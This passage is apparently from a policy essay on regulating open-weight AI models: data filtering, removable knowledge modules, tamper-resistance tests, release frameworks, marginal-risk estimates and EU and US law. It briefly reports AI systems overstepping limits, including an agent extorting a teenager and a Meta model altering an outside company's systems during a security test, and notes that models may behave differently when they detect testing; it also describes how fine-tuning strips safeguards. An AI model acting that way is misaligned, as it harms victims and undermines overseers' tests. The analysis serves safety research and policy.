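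This result does not contradict *Deep Ignorance*, because removing half the documents on a subject is very different from removing all of them. The documents overlap, so a model trained on the remaining half can still learn most of the subject. O'Brien and colleagues tried to remove every relevant document and accepted the loss of many harmless ones. The gpt-oss comparison also provides little evidence about durability, because the filtering produced no measurable ignorance for an attacker to overcome.

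Wallace and colleagues saw some hope in the result, because if halving the biology data made so little difference, putting more of it back might not help an attacker much. This offers little reassurance if the model already has the knowledge.

Casper and colleagues conclude that filtering can work, but its success may depend on the details of how a developer does it. They add that exact comparison is difficult because model cards often omit how much data the developer removed and how much computing power it spent on filtering. A law that only required developers to filter their data would treat the two projects alike, although only one produced a model that lacked the filtered knowledge.

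### Why the method does not transfer to law-following

Casper and colleagues conclude more broadly from this research that filtering out an entire field of science or engineering can build a lasting safeguard, but filtering out simpler tendencies, such as toxic language or willingness to help with harmful requests, does not. Filtering out very narrow scientific topics does not seem to have a lasting effect either. Several people worked on both this paper and *Deep Ignorance*, so the two are not independent, but the conclusion also draws on other teams' experiments.

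One of those teams had trained models on data from which it had removed toxic and harmful text. O'Brien and colleagues tested these models and found that they did not consistently resist fine-tuning better than unfiltered ones. In some earlier experiments, filtered models were easier to manipulate through prompts. O'Brien and colleagues speculate that a developer can remove every document containing a precise scientific fact because such documents are a small share of the data, while a model can learn a tendency such as rudeness from almost any text because it requires no precise knowledge.

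Law-following is a disposition, so a developer cannot produce it by leaving a subject out of the training data. No set of documents contains lawlessness the way virology papers contain virology. Removing material about crime could even make a model less lawful. An agent needs to know what insider trading is before it can decline to do it, and the court judgments that explain a fraud also describe how the fraudster carried it out. In the copyright experiment, many violations happened because the agent never looked at the licence, and a model that had never read about copyright would have had even less reason to look.

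Leaving specialist knowledge out of a model's training data can still prevent a few crimes that require rare expertise, such as making a biological weapon. It would do little to prevent the extortion scenario in *Law-Following AI*, which does not depend on any field of science that a developer could leave out.

A developer might instead instil the disposition earlier in training. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) cites research in which further fine-tuning quickly erased behaviour learned in fine-tuning, while behaviour learned in pretraining was far more robust. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) tested the idea more directly by shaping models' dispositions during pretraining, then fine-tuning the models on multiple-choice questions and Python code. The improvement in their dispositions survived the fine-tuning. This is the best evidence that dispositions need not be fragile, and a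 developer could try the same approach with law-following.

However, that fine-tuning was benign, resembling what a law firm might do to a model and not what a criminal would do. The result suggests that early training could protect a disposition from accidental loss, but it doesn't show whether the disposition would survive a deliberate attempt to remove it.

### Removable modules

Filtering also has a practical drawback, because it withholds dangerous knowledge from vaccine researchers as well as criminals. In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) tried to keep such knowledge in a part of the model that the developer can delete, using a method they call gradient-routed auxiliary modules (GRAM). Most of the team worked at AE Studio, with collaborators from Anthropic.

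GRAM adds small groups of neurons, called modules, to every layer of the model, one for each sensitive subject. The model learns from ordinary text in the usual way. When it trains on a virology text, it uses both its general weights and the virology module to predict the words. The module always learns from the text, but in the main experiment the general weights learned from it only about half the time. Virology knowledge therefore builds up largely in the module, and if the developer deletes the module after training, the model loses most of its knowledge specific to virology.

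The researchers tested this on a model with 800 million parameters and four subjects: virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and a rarely used programming language. Deleting a subject's module worked about as well as never training the model on that subject, and general performance stayed close to normal. Because each subject could be kept or removed, one training run gave the developer 16 possible configurations. In further runs with models of 50 million to 5 billion parameters, removal was more thorough in larger models.

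GRAM also handles badly labelled data better than filtering does. Roland and colleagues measure how much a model still knows about a subject by the fraction of ordinary training a normal model would need to predict text on that subject equally well. A score of 1 means the model has lost no knowledge of the subject. When half the training data had no labels, the score was 0.85 with filtering and 0.60 with GRAM. Neither score is close to zero, partly because general skill with language helps a model predict text on any subject.

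The evidence on tampering is thinner. GRAM resisted attempts to recover the removed knowledge about as well as filtering did, and much better than a method that tries to remove knowledge from a finished model. But the simulated attacker had only about half a million tokens of training data, roughly 1/600 of the amount in *Deep Ignorance*. The researchers call this attacker limited and expect a better-supplied one to recover some of the knowledge, even from filtered models.

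For an open-weight release, a developer could delete the sensitive modules before publishing the weights and keep the complete model on its own servers for vetted users. In a July 2026 statement on open-weight models, Anthropic mentioned modular training as a possibly promising way to make them safer. Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* calls the results preliminary and says the company has not used GRAM in any production model and may never do so. Some dangerous knowledge may be too entangled with useful knowledge to separate. Roland and colleagues also do not know whether the later stages of training, in which a model learns to follow instructions, would strengthen or weaken the separation.

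GRAM does no more than filtering does to make law-following last, because it sorts text by subject. If a developer somehow gathered a model's law-following into one module, anyone with the weights could delete that module. A module that absorbed lawless behaviour during training might be more useful, because the developer could delete it before release. Roland and colleagues did not test this, and the poor results from filtering for toxicity are a reason to doubt that it would work.

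### What a duty could demand

A law that required open-weight models to follow the law would have to state how durable that behaviour must be. It could require that the behaviour be permanent, that removing it cost at least a set amount, or that the developer make a reasonable effort to make it last.

No developer could honestly promise that a model's law-following will be permanent. Casper and colleagues maintain that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any model's safeguards, and that developers can only hope to make this difficult. A regulator could not confirm such a promise either, because testing can show that a safeguard fails but cannot rule out untried attacks. Trying to make safeguards permanent can also make a model much less capable. *TamperBench* reports on a version of Llama 3 with special defences, which complied with harmful requests somewhat less than the ordinary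 version after tampering. But even before tampering, it scored about 0.18 on a test of general knowledge and reasoning, compared with 0.45 for the ordinary version. A rule that demanded permanence would effectively ban publishing the weights of any model it covered.

A more realistic standard would set a minimum difficulty for removing a model's law-following. Testing laboratories already rate safes by how many minutes they withstand a skilled burglar, and a regulator could rate models in a similar way. It would first have to choose a unit. Different researchers count training steps, tokens, computing power or effort, and they have no standard procedure. Steps are a poor choice, because 10,000 of them can take less than a day. Money is easier to understand, but computing gets cheaper, so a model that met the threshold at release might fall below it later, when the developer could no longer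 strengthen the released copies.

The result also depends heavily on who runs the test. Developers of defences often report that they withstand thousands or tens of thousands of training examples, but according to Casper and colleagues, outside teams have found that even the best give way after several hundred training steps. Weak tests can also mislead, as Hossain and colleagues show by measuring compliance with harmful requests on a scale from 0 to 1. Against a deliberately weakened attack, one defence cut the attacked model's score from 0.56 to 0.07. Against a full-strength attack, no configuration of the defences in that comparison kept the score below 0.82, so a certificate based on the weakened attack would have given no assurance against the stronger one. Even a rigorous test finds only the easiest method that the testers thought of, so the minimum effort needed to defeat a defence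 may be lower than the test indicates.

A threshold also has to account for copying. Tse and colleagues divide potential attackers into four groups, from ordinary users to organisations with resources like the developer's, and observe that an expert group can strip a model's safeguards and publish the result for everyone else. If removal costs $100,000 and 10,000 people download the altered copy, that is $10 each. The threshold would therefore have to be high enough to deter the most capable group likely to share its work. That may be possible for specialist knowledge, where good data is expensive, but no threshold that current methods can meet for dispositions would stop a determined attacker.

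A reasonable-effort standard judges the developer's conduct rather than the weights. O'Keefe and colleagues use this kind of standard in their sample rule for developers. It is the easiest standard to verify, because a regulator can ask what the developer did and inspect the records. One possible benchmark comes from the gpt-oss model card, where OpenAI states that developers should test for a "reasonable range of ways" in which a malicious party could feasibly modify an open-weight model.

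Industry custom would be a poor guide to what is reasonable. When Casper and colleagues surveyed the field, gpt-oss was the only frontier open-weight model they knew of whose developer had reported adversarial fine-tuning tests before release. O'Brien and colleagues found that several leading developers mentioned filtering their data, but none explained precisely what they had removed or how they had checked that the filtering worked. A duty of reasonable effort would need to require developers to record these details and show them to a regulator. Cryptographers are also developing proofs of training, which could let a developer demonstrate that a model went through a particular training process without publishing the details.

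A developer could fully meet this standard and still release a model that a stranger could modify in an afternoon to ignore the law. A legislature could partly address this by also requiring that the model still follow the law after ordinary fine-tuning. A regulator could check this by fine-tuning the model on a few harmless business datasets and then repeating tests such as the copyright task. *Alignment Pretraining* gives some reason to think that developers could pass. The requirement would protect the law firm that only wanted its contracts in the house style, but it would not stop a criminal from deliberately training the model to break the law.

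## Attaching the duty to the decision to release

Someone has to check whether the developer has met a reasonable-effort standard, and the obvious time to check is at release. Until then the developer can still retrain the model, delay it or offer it only through its own servers. Dries Buytaert, who founded the open-source web-publishing project Drupal, argues in *Responsibility follows control* (2026) that whoever controls a choice should be responsible for it. Developers control training, testing and release, companies that build products control what a model can reach, and users control deliberate misuse. Buytaert favours open weights, but he accepts that for a very dangerous model, release "could be the last moment anyone had meaningful control".

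A duty at release is also comparatively easy to enforce, because there are few developers near the frontier and they know when they are about to publish. But developers and regulators must both judge the model by what strangers might later do with it, which is difficult.

### A release procedure, step by step

Tse and colleagues adapt ordinary risk management to open-weight models near the frontier. Their framework, which the safety organisation Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI published in November 2026, is not binding. But the framework and OpenAI's preparations for gpt-oss in 2025 give a fair idea of what a law could require developers to do before publishing weights.

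The developer first tests the model in the form it plans to release. These tests show what an honest user will get, including how often the model refuses harmful and harmless requests. They show less about how dangerous the model is. Tse and colleagues point out that sending requests to a model gives only a lower bound on its worst behaviour, because anyone who can change the weights may be able to elicit worse. They add that frontier models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, so good behaviour in a test may not continue after release.

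The developer then removes the safeguards itself and tests the result. Wallace and colleagues did this for gpt-oss. They trained the model on tasks related to creating a biological threat, letting it browse the web, and on capture-the-flag hacking challenges, in which the solver breaks into a deliberately vulnerable system to find a hidden piece of text. Tse and colleagues want developers to try other methods too, such as merging the model with another one or deleting parts of it, and to give auditors full access to the weights. They cite evidence that removing safeguards increases dangerous abilities more in larger models, so a developer that tested only a smaller version could underestimate the danger.

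The next step is to compare the model with tools that people already have. Even after its hostile training, gpt-oss did worse in both fields than o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had rated below "High", the level at which its own rules require extra safeguards. Compared with other open-weight models, gpt-oss raised the biological ability available to the public slightly at most. Tse and colleagues would base the amount of testing on this comparison. A model that exceeds the best closed models would need the most intensive tests and an outside audit, while one far below them would need only a simplified evaluation.

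If doubts remain, the developer can release the model in stages. Z.AI did so with GLM-5.3 in 2026, citing the risk that people could use it for harm as well as good. It first let vetted security partners evaluate the model in controlled settings, then widened access and offered an API, and published the full weights only after finishing its safety evaluations. Z.AI helped write the framework, so its example is not independent evidence that staging works. Staging should still help a developer catch a fault like GPT-4o's sycophancy while the fault can be corrected. A hosted stage cannot show what people will do once they can retrain the model, so it cannot replace the tampering tests.

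Tse and colleagues sort models into three zones to guide the developer's decision. The developer may release a green model in full, provided that the risk is acceptable even from maliciously altered copies. A red model stays private, at least until a new evaluation. For a yellow model, which falls between the two, the developer might give vetted researchers access or host the model while it considers publishing the weights. A hosted provider can manage a yellow model with identity checks and filters, but these are lost on release, so more models have to stay at least partly closed. The framework recommends an overall judgement of who could misuse the model, what they could do with it, where people will run it and how well society could cope. It sets no numerical thresholds between the zones, so a regulator would find it hard to enforce against a developer that judged differently.

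OpenAI delayed gpt-oss for extra testing in July 2025, concluded that the model was not substantially more dangerous than what already existed, and decided on its own to publish it. In *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel call this approach sensible but object that it compared the model with a baseline that keeps changing, under internal rules and without outside oversight. OpenAI asked outside experts to review its testing method, but they had no power to stop the release.

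Finally, the developer records what it tested, what it found and why it went ahead. Tse and colleagues also recommend repeating the relevant tests whenever the training data, the model's design, its tools or the form of release changes materially. Without the record, nobody could tell which tests to repeat. A court deciding whether the release was negligent would also need it.

### Marginal risk in numbers

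Comparing a model with existing tools sounds simple, but the answer depends on quantities that nobody measures well. The following example uses invented numbers throughout. A developer has a model that could help criminals break into small companies' computers, and it wants to know how much harm the release would add each year:

Added yearly harm = attempts × share without working safeguards × (success rate with the model − success rate with the best alternative) × loss per success

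Suppose criminals make 1,000 attempts a year and each success costs the victim $1 million. In 90% of attempts, the model's safeguards fail because someone has removed or bypassed them. These attempts succeed 3% of the time, against 2% with the best alternative. The added harm is 1,000 × 0.9 × 0.01 × $1 million, or $9 million a year. Under the formula's assumptions, a criminal blocked by the safeguards uses the alternative instead, so the model adds no harm in those cases.

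| Case | Share without working safeguards | Success rate with the best alternative | Added yearly harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open release | 0.9 | 2% | $9 million |
| Hosted model | 0.2 | 2% | $2 million |
| Open release when a better alternative exists | 0.9 | 2.9% | $0.9 million |

Publishing a model's weights adds $7 million a year in harm compared with hosting the same model. But openly releasing a model when other tools are nearly as good adds less harm than hosting one that is well ahead of its rivals. A rule based only on whether the weights were public would treat the less harmful of these two releases as the more harmful one.

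The result depends heavily on a small difference between two small rates. To distinguish a 3% success rate from 2%, a tester would need nearly 4,000 attempts with each tool, assuming an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. Distinguishing 3% from 2.9% would take about 450,000 with each. Nobody can run that many realistic break-ins, so developers rely on substitutes such as capture-the-flag challenges. These can show that one model is better than another, but not how many more crimes would succeed.

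The formula also holds the number of attempts fixed, although an easy tool might attract people who would not otherwise have tried. If the release brought in 200 such people a year, the full 3% success rate would count for the 90% without working safeguards, because they would otherwise have done nothing. That would add $5.4 million. The formula also leaves out the release's benefits, including the help that defenders get from a model they can run on their own machines. A regulator would have to weigh those benefits separately before deciding that $9 million was too much.

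### Whether rivals make restraint pointless

Developers often argue that if they withhold a model, someone else will publish an equally capable one, so the public loses the benefits and gains no protection. Some evidence supports this argument. Özcan and colleagues note that DeepSeek and Alibaba released open-weight models of similar capability within weeks of gpt-oss, without presenting comparable evaluations. The Manhattan Institute, a US think tank, reports in *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* that Chinese models accounted for 41% of open-weight model downloads on Hugging Face in the year to February 2026, compared with 36.5% for American models. It also cites a UK AI Security Institute finding that the best open Chinese models trail the most capable closed models by only four to seven months on hacking tasks, down from six to ten in 2025.

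In the formula, the argument is a claim about the best alternative. If an equally good model is already public, the difference in success rates is zero and the claim is correct. If a rival will publish one in six months, the release still adds $4.5 million of harm in the first half of the year. If the rival has only an even chance of publishing at all, the expected added harm for the whole year rises to $6.75 million. A regulator could therefore accept comparisons with tools that people can already get, but give much less weight to a developer's predictions about its competitors.

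Those predictions can also become self-fulfilling. If every developer expects the others to publish, each has a reason to publish first, and its rivals' releases then seem to confirm that holding back would have been useless. A law that binds all developers in a market can change this, which no company can do by holding back alone.

Foreign developers are harder to regulate. MacCarthy (2026), in *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, argues that the law should still act, because countries ban guns and child sexual abuse material even though some people evade the bans, and because most people get weights through platforms and cloud companies that a government can regulate. He would require both foreign and domestic models to pass safety tests before being sold in the United States, and would seek China's cooperation on the most serious risks. This could keep a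 dangerous model out of ordinary businesses and make it less convenient for criminals, but it would not stop a capable group abroad from downloading it. MacCarthy sees jurisdiction as the real enforcement problem.

Even a short delay has value if people use it. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights*, a blog post that is neutral about open-weight models, estimates that the best closed models are about six months ahead of open ones. It suggests that closed models could provide early warning of a danger and help people prepare for it. A software company could fix vulnerabilities in six months, but developing and distributing a vaccine would probably take longer.

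### What irreversibility adds

The yearly figures leave out how long the harm lasts. In the example, a hosted provider that found and fixed the problem after three months would have added $0.5 million of harm. The developer of the open-weight model could not do the same, and the $9 million would recur each year for as long as the model stayed better than the alternatives. That advantage normally shrinks, and once an equally good model is public, copies of the older one add little further harm. The added harm therefore need not continue forever, even though the release is irreversible.

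The stronger reason for caution is that the developer's estimate might be wrong. If the true success rate is 5% instead of 3%, the added harm is $27 million a year. A hosted provider can respond when it learns this, but an open-weight developer has already made its only decision using the mistaken estimate. The rate can also rise after release, as people connect the model to better tools. Tse and colleagues conclude that a danger threshold should be set at a lower level of measured ability for open-weight models than for hosted ones, but they do not calculate how much lower.

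Comparing each release only with the latest alternative can also hide the harm that builds up over successive releases. Suppose ten developers in turn each publish a model that raises criminals' success rate by 0.1 percentage points over the one before. Each can truthfully report that its release adds only $0.9 million in harm a year, but together the releases raise the success rate from 2% to 3% and yearly harm by $9 million. Tse and colleagues want developers to review these cumulative trends periodically. A regulator could go further and require developers to compare each model with both the best tools now available and the best available on a fixed earlier date.

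An Astral Codex Ten post takes the opposite view and argues for waiting until the first serious harm. It says governments dislike preparing for disasters but react strongly once one has begun, so a wave of hacking would bring restrictions long before society collapsed. It also says that most bioterrorists have been incompetent, and that AI would probably make them slightly more effective before it made them much more effective. The post concedes that, because attacks are so rare and AI improves so quickly, a small attack might not come in time to serve as a warning. Waiting has another weakness, because a ban that stopped the next release could not withdraw the weights that made the first attack possible.

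### Positions on open release

In July 2026, after reports that US officials were considering restrictions on Chinese open-weight models, more than 230 companies and organisations signed a letter defending open weights. The signatories included Microsoft, Nvidia, Meta, Amazon, Hugging Face and OpenAI. They argued that open weights widen access to AI, strengthen competition and give customers more control. They also claimed that openness makes safeguards easier to develop and that broad access helps defenders more than attackers. They wanted targeted legal and commercial measures against distillation, in which one company trains its model on the outputs of another company's model.

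Anthropic did not sign the letter. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, agreed with much of it in Anthropic's July statement and denied that the company had ever sought a ban on open-weight models. He doubted the two claims about safety. In biology, he wrote, an attacker with a sufficiently capable model might turn a virus into a weapon quickly, while defenders would need years to respond. He proposed mandatory tests of all sufficiently capable models, open or closed, for dangers in hacking and biology and for alignment problems, meaning dangerous behaviour that the developer did not intend. Less capable models from startups and universities would be exempt. The tests, rather than an advance assumption, would determine whether an open model poses extra risk. Both sides have commercial interests, since Anthropic sells access to closed models and Nvidia sells the chips on which people run open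 ones.

Buytaert would make it harder to stop a release. He thinks governments should block one only if they have clear evidence that publishing the model would make catastrophic harm much easier than existing tools do, and that blocking it would meaningfully reduce that danger rather than just send people to another country or website. By July 2026 he had seen no public evidence that any open-weight model met the first condition, though he expected one to do so eventually. For less serious harms he prefers layers of rules, as with cars, where manufacturers certify the vehicle and drivers need a licence.

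Özcan and colleagues, writing for the Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, argue in *Beyond the Binary* (2025) that the burden of proof should fall on developers, who should publish an advanced model only when there is credible evidence that they can manage the risks. Most models could remain open. Those above a danger threshold but valuable to science would be available only to verified researchers, as some medical databases are, or through a sandbox, a controlled environment where people can use the model without obtaining its weights. Özcan and colleagues accept that some future models might be too dangerous for any open tier, and that most of the world would then have no access to them.

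The two approaches lead to different decisions when the evidence is unclear. For example, tests might suggest that a model could slightly help someone make a biological weapon, without showing how much. Buytaert would let the developer publish, because the government would need clear evidence of danger to stop the release. Özcan and colleagues would restrict the model, because they expect the developer to show clearly that it is safe. Unclear evidence will probably be common, since the relevant success rates are so hard to measure, so more decisions may depend on who has the burden of proof than on the test results.

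The Manhattan Institute, by contrast, wants the law to encourage release. AI companies want an antitrust safe harbor, which would let them cooperate against security threats and distillation without liability under competition law. In exchange, the institute would require companies that use it to publish capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule, once each model had passed an independent risk evaluation. It hopes that regular American releases would draw developers away from Chinese models. The evaluator would have real influence but would also face pressure to pass models, because if one failed, the company would miss its schedule and the public would lose a release that the government had bargained for.

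### Catastrophe and ordinary lawbreaking

None of these proposals requires a developer to test whether its model follows the law in ordinary work. Amodei's alignment tests come closest, because an agent that breaks into another company's computers without being told to is both misaligned and acting unlawfully. But a model could pass those tests and still choose copyrighted pictures or commit fraud when its user asks. Buytaert explicitly excludes fraud and ordinary abuse from the catastrophic harms that could justify blocking a release. Tse and colleagues adopt thresholds for hacking, biological threats, large-scale manipulation and loss of control.

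Their focus on catastrophe makes sense when the remedy is to stop publication. It would be disproportionate to withhold a useful model from everyone because it sometimes infringes copyright when choosing a photograph. But a release duty can require tests and disclosure without blocking publication, and small violations can add up. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that honest businesses use an open-weight model for a million image-selection jobs a year. It infringes copyright in 50% of them, compared with 40% for the model they would otherwise have used, and each infringement costs the owner $20. The release adds $2 million of harm a year, as much as the hosted model in the hacking example, even though no criminal has removed a safeguard.

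A developer could run tests like Copyright-Bench and the purchasing experiment before release and publish the results, so that businesses could compare models. The tests would cost little compared with training a frontier model. But developers might train their models to pass the published tests without making them more lawful in other situations, so a regulator would need to change the tasks regularly.

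### What the law requires at release

The European Union's AI Act exempts open-weight developers from some duties. Under Article 53, a developer need not prepare the technical documentation required of other developers if it releases a general-purpose model under a free and open-source licence and publishes the weights and information about the model's design and use. It must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. The exemption does not apply if the model poses systemic risk, which the Act presumes when training has used more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (basic calculations). The European Commission can also designate a model trained with fewer operations as posing systemic risk.

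Article 55 then imposes the same duties on developers of open and closed models. They must assess and mitigate systemic risks, report serious incidents, protect the model against theft and evaluate it, including through adversarial testing. These duties come from the Act, although Tse and colleagues attribute them to the EU's Code of Practice, which is a voluntary guide to complying with the Act. According to Özcan and colleagues, the Code encourages developers to concentrate on safeguards before release and to warn the companies that build on their models, because open-weight models are hard to monitor afterwards.

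The Act does not make developers wait for approval before release. The Commission gained the power to enforce these rules in August 2026, and can impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also ask a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, though a recall would not remove copies people have already downloaded.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, took effect in January 2026. It covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the European threshold. Its definition of deployment includes making a model available for others to use, modify or copy, so publishing weights triggers its duties. By the time of release, every developer of such a model must publish a transparency report stating the model's intended uses and any restrictions on use. Developers with more than $500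 million in annual revenue must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk and say how far outside evaluators took part. They must publish a general safety framework and follow it. The state attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million for each violation.

SB 53 does not set a level of danger at which a developer must keep its weights private. A company that honestly describes a high threshold, tests against it and publishes accurate reports complies with the statute. The Act also defines catastrophic risk narrowly, requiring that a single incident threaten to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The statute lists extortion by an agent acting without human oversight among its dangers, but the extortion of one 16-year-old would fall far below that threshold.

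When a developer assesses catastrophic risk under SB 53, it may disregard information from its model only if people can already find that information in a similar form outside a foundation model, meaning a broadly capable AI model like its own. The developer can therefore point to a textbook but not to a rival's open-weight model. For this kind of information, a developer could not excuse one of the ten small steps in the earlier example by pointing to the others.

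In 2025, New York's legislature passed a version of the RAISE Act that would have forbidden a developer to deploy a frontier model if doing so created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Later amendments removed that prohibition and brought the Act close to California's disclosure law. The Act takes effect on January 1, 2027, and requires developers to publish a safety framework, issue a transparency report when they release a model, and report incidents faster than under California's law.

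Thresholds based on computing power can also miss capable open-weight models. Amodei notes that distillation takes far less computing than training a model from scratch. A developer that distilled a leading closed model could approach that model's abilities while staying under 10²⁶ operations, and would then have no duties under SB 53. In Europe, the Commission's power to designate models helps if it learns of the model in time.

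### The White House exemption

US federal policy has moved towards testing before release, but only for closed models so far. In June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order asking AI companies to voluntarily give the government access to their most advanced models up to 30 days before release. Reuters' *Trump advisers tell AI firms open-weight models will not be put through safety tests* reports that officials told companies on August 4 that the government would not test open-weight models. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), the unpublished framework covers only closed models with state-of-the-art abilities and national security risks, and states that nothing in it restricts open models after release. The Straits Times' *China's open-weight AI models to be spared US tests, sources say* reports that the exemption includes Chinese models.

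*Trump's AI exemption isn't an oversight gap. It's a national security masterstroke* (Washington Examiner, 2026) defends the decision by arguing that open and closed models have different life cycles and security properties, so treating them identically would produce paperwork without equal protection. This is a good objection to copying rules about monitoring or user accounts, which open-weight developers cannot follow, but a weak objection to requiring tests before release, when the developer of an open-weight model has as much control as any other developer.

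MacCarthy's example is Meta's closed model Muse Spark 1.1, which reached an outside company's systems during a security test and altered them. Meta plans to publish the weights of the next version, Muse Spark 1.2, and MacCarthy sees no reason why that should excuse it from the same tests. To the objection that people can simply remove an open model's safeguards, he replies that fine-tuning can remove a closed model's safeguards too. The comparison is incomplete, because a provider that offers fine-tuning on its own servers can watch for abuse and stop it. A better answer is to test the model with its safeguards removed, as OpenAI did, so that the result does not depend on users leaving them in place.

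The exemption may not last. Mitchell (2026), in *SCOOP*, reported that officials at the same August meeting said including open-weight models was under consideration. A week later, PYMNTS's *White House AI Testing Shift Could Put Open Models Back in the Risk File* (2026) relayed a report that the White House was preparing to include powerful ones. *Белый дом готовит проверки открытых ИИ-моделей до релиза* (2026), a Russian account of the same plan, says it would cover open models once they are as capable as the most advanced closed ones, and that officials had not published the criteria. The order forbids treating the review as a licence, so even an extended programme would leave the release decision to the developer.

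Foreign developers would probably stay outside the White House framework. In Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026), the lobbyist Joseph Hoefer says that a framework built on voluntary cooperation was "never going to be the right tool for Kimi K3 or Qwen". Secrecy limits what the public can learn even about companies that take part. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported in September that neither the companies nor the government had to disclose a review's results, or even that it had taken place.

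Mandatory testing would also need a capable tester. The Commerce Department division that assesses new AI systems receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget. The Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting to the White House* (2026) found in November that the division had no permanent head and had stopped publishing its research.

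## Duties of those who modify a released model

Tests at release cover the published model and any changes the testers thought to try, but anyone can later make a version that nobody has tested. Modifiers know what they changed and why, and the original developer usually does not, which is a good reason to give modifiers some legal duties. But a rule broad enough to cover everyone who removes a model's refusals could also cover a law firm that only modified a model to write contracts in its house style. There are also many modifiers. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025) reports that Hugging Face alone hosted over 900,000 models, many of which seemed to be modified versions of others.

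### The European one-third line

The EU's AI Act places most duties for general-purpose models on the "provider", which for an open-weight model is normally the developer that publishes it. The Act is unclear about when someone who modifies a model also becomes a provider. Hacker and Holweg, in *The regulation of fine-tuning*, trace the problem to Article 25, under which someone who substantially modifies an AI system becomes its provider only if the system counts as high-risk, as many recruitment tools do. Recital 109, in the Act's preamble, limits the duties that follow from fine-tuning a general-purpose model to the fine-tuning itself, but does not specify who has those duties.

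Hacker and Holweg argue that those who modify a released model must sometimes have legal duties for it. They imagine an organisation that fine-tunes a powerful model on hate speech. If only original developers had duties, this organisation would have none. The original developer would have none for the hateful version either, because it did not make that version.

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models*, published in July 2025, address when someone who modifies a model becomes a provider. According to the Commission's *General FAQ*, this happens only in exceptional circumstances, when the modifier uses more than one third of the computing power that went into training the original model. The Commission chose a high threshold so that most people who fine-tune models would stay outside the rules.

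The Commission will base its enforcement on the guidelines, although they are not legally binding and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. The guidelines may also leave more room for judgement than the FAQ suggests. In *General-purpose AI models*, the law firm CMS describes the main test as whether the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk, with the one-third threshold as a rule of thumb. On that reading, the Commission could still treat someone as a provider after a small but dangerous change, though it has given modifiers little reason to expect this.

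For a model trained with 3 × 10²⁵ operations, the one-third threshold is 10²⁵ operations. Fine-tuning it for ten hours on one chip that performs 10¹⁵ operations a second takes 3.6 × 10¹⁹ operations, which is less than four millionths of the threshold. The same chip would need about 317 years to reach it.

The threshold for becoming a provider also rises with the computing power used to train the original model. If the developer had used ten times as much, the modifier could too before becoming a provider. But removing the safeguards from a larger model is likely to be more dangerous. If the modifier doesn't know the original figure and can't estimate it, the threshold is a third of 10²⁵ operations for models with systemic risk and a third of 10²³ for others, according to the law firm Freshfields. The ten-hour run would use about 0.001% of the higher threshold and 0.1% of the lower one.

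Several people often modify the same open-weight model in turn, and each may add a little training. Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) notes that the guidelines do not specify whether one modifier's successive changes count together towards the threshold, and advises companies to keep a running total. Adding up changes by different people would be harder, because a modifier may not know what earlier ones did.

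Modifiers who do exceed the threshold have limited duties. According to the FAQ, they need to document only their changes and any new training data, so they do not have to describe work they did not do. But this documentation may contain little information about the danger. Someone who removes a model's refusals, for example, might need to report only a few dozen training examples, even though the harmful knowledge was already in the original model. Williams and colleagues describe a stricter approach in aviation, where a company that alters a certified aircraft must show that the whole aircraft is still safe, not only the new part.

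### California's $10 million line

California's legislature chose a different threshold in SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024. According to the copy in AGORA's online collection of AI laws, *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024), someone who fine-tuned a model covered by the bill would have become a developer if the fine-tuning used at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations and cost more than $10 million. At an assumed $2 an hour for the chip in the example, that much computing would cost about $17 million, while the ten-hour run would cost $20.

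The bill would have made the original developer responsible for anticipating cheaper modifications, which it expressly defined to include removing safeguards. Developers would have had to test for the risks of modified versions, and could not have released a model if there was an unreasonable risk that it or a derivative would cause mass casualties or comparably grave harm. They would also have needed the ability to shut down their models, but only the copies they controlled, so open-weight developers could have met this requirement.

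Read literally, the bill's definition of a derivative covered a fine-tuned copy only if the fine-tuning cost more than $10 million. That would have left out most of the cheap changes that the developer was meant to anticipate. A court might have read the clause more sensibly, but the bill was vetoed, so no court had to interpret it.

### What computing power fails to measure

Both thresholds are based on how much training a modifier did, which is a poor guide to how the model's behaviour changed. Removing refusals takes so little training that a modifier can turn a law-following agent into a henchman using less computing power than it takes to teach the same model a new language.

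Measuring a modification by the computing power it used can miss even large gains in ability. Williams and colleagues cite a study of techniques for improving finished models, such as teaching them to use a web browser. Most of the techniques raised test scores more than a fivefold increase in training computation would have, and many raised them more than a twentyfold increase would have. Techniques that involved fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training.

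The threshold can also place a provider's duties on the wrong people. Hacker and Holweg cite an estimate that training after the initial stage accounted for 40% of the computing used to create OpenAI's o1. A company that used a similar amount to make an open-weight model more likely to comply with the law could become its provider, while someone who removed the model's refusals with very little computing would not.

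Computing power is still a practical measure because a company can estimate it before starting work, and honest modifiers can clearly tell whether they exceed the one-third threshold. Hacker and Holweg therefore keep that threshold but add a second test based on a modification's effects.

### Federated compliance

Under Hacker and Holweg's proposal, a modifier who stays below the computing threshold must still carry out consequence scanning, which means listing the people the changed model could affect and working out how it might harm them. The method comes from failure mode and effects analysis, which engineers use to rank possible faults by how severe, how likely and how hard to detect they are. A modifier who finds a major new risk becomes a provider, however little computing they used.

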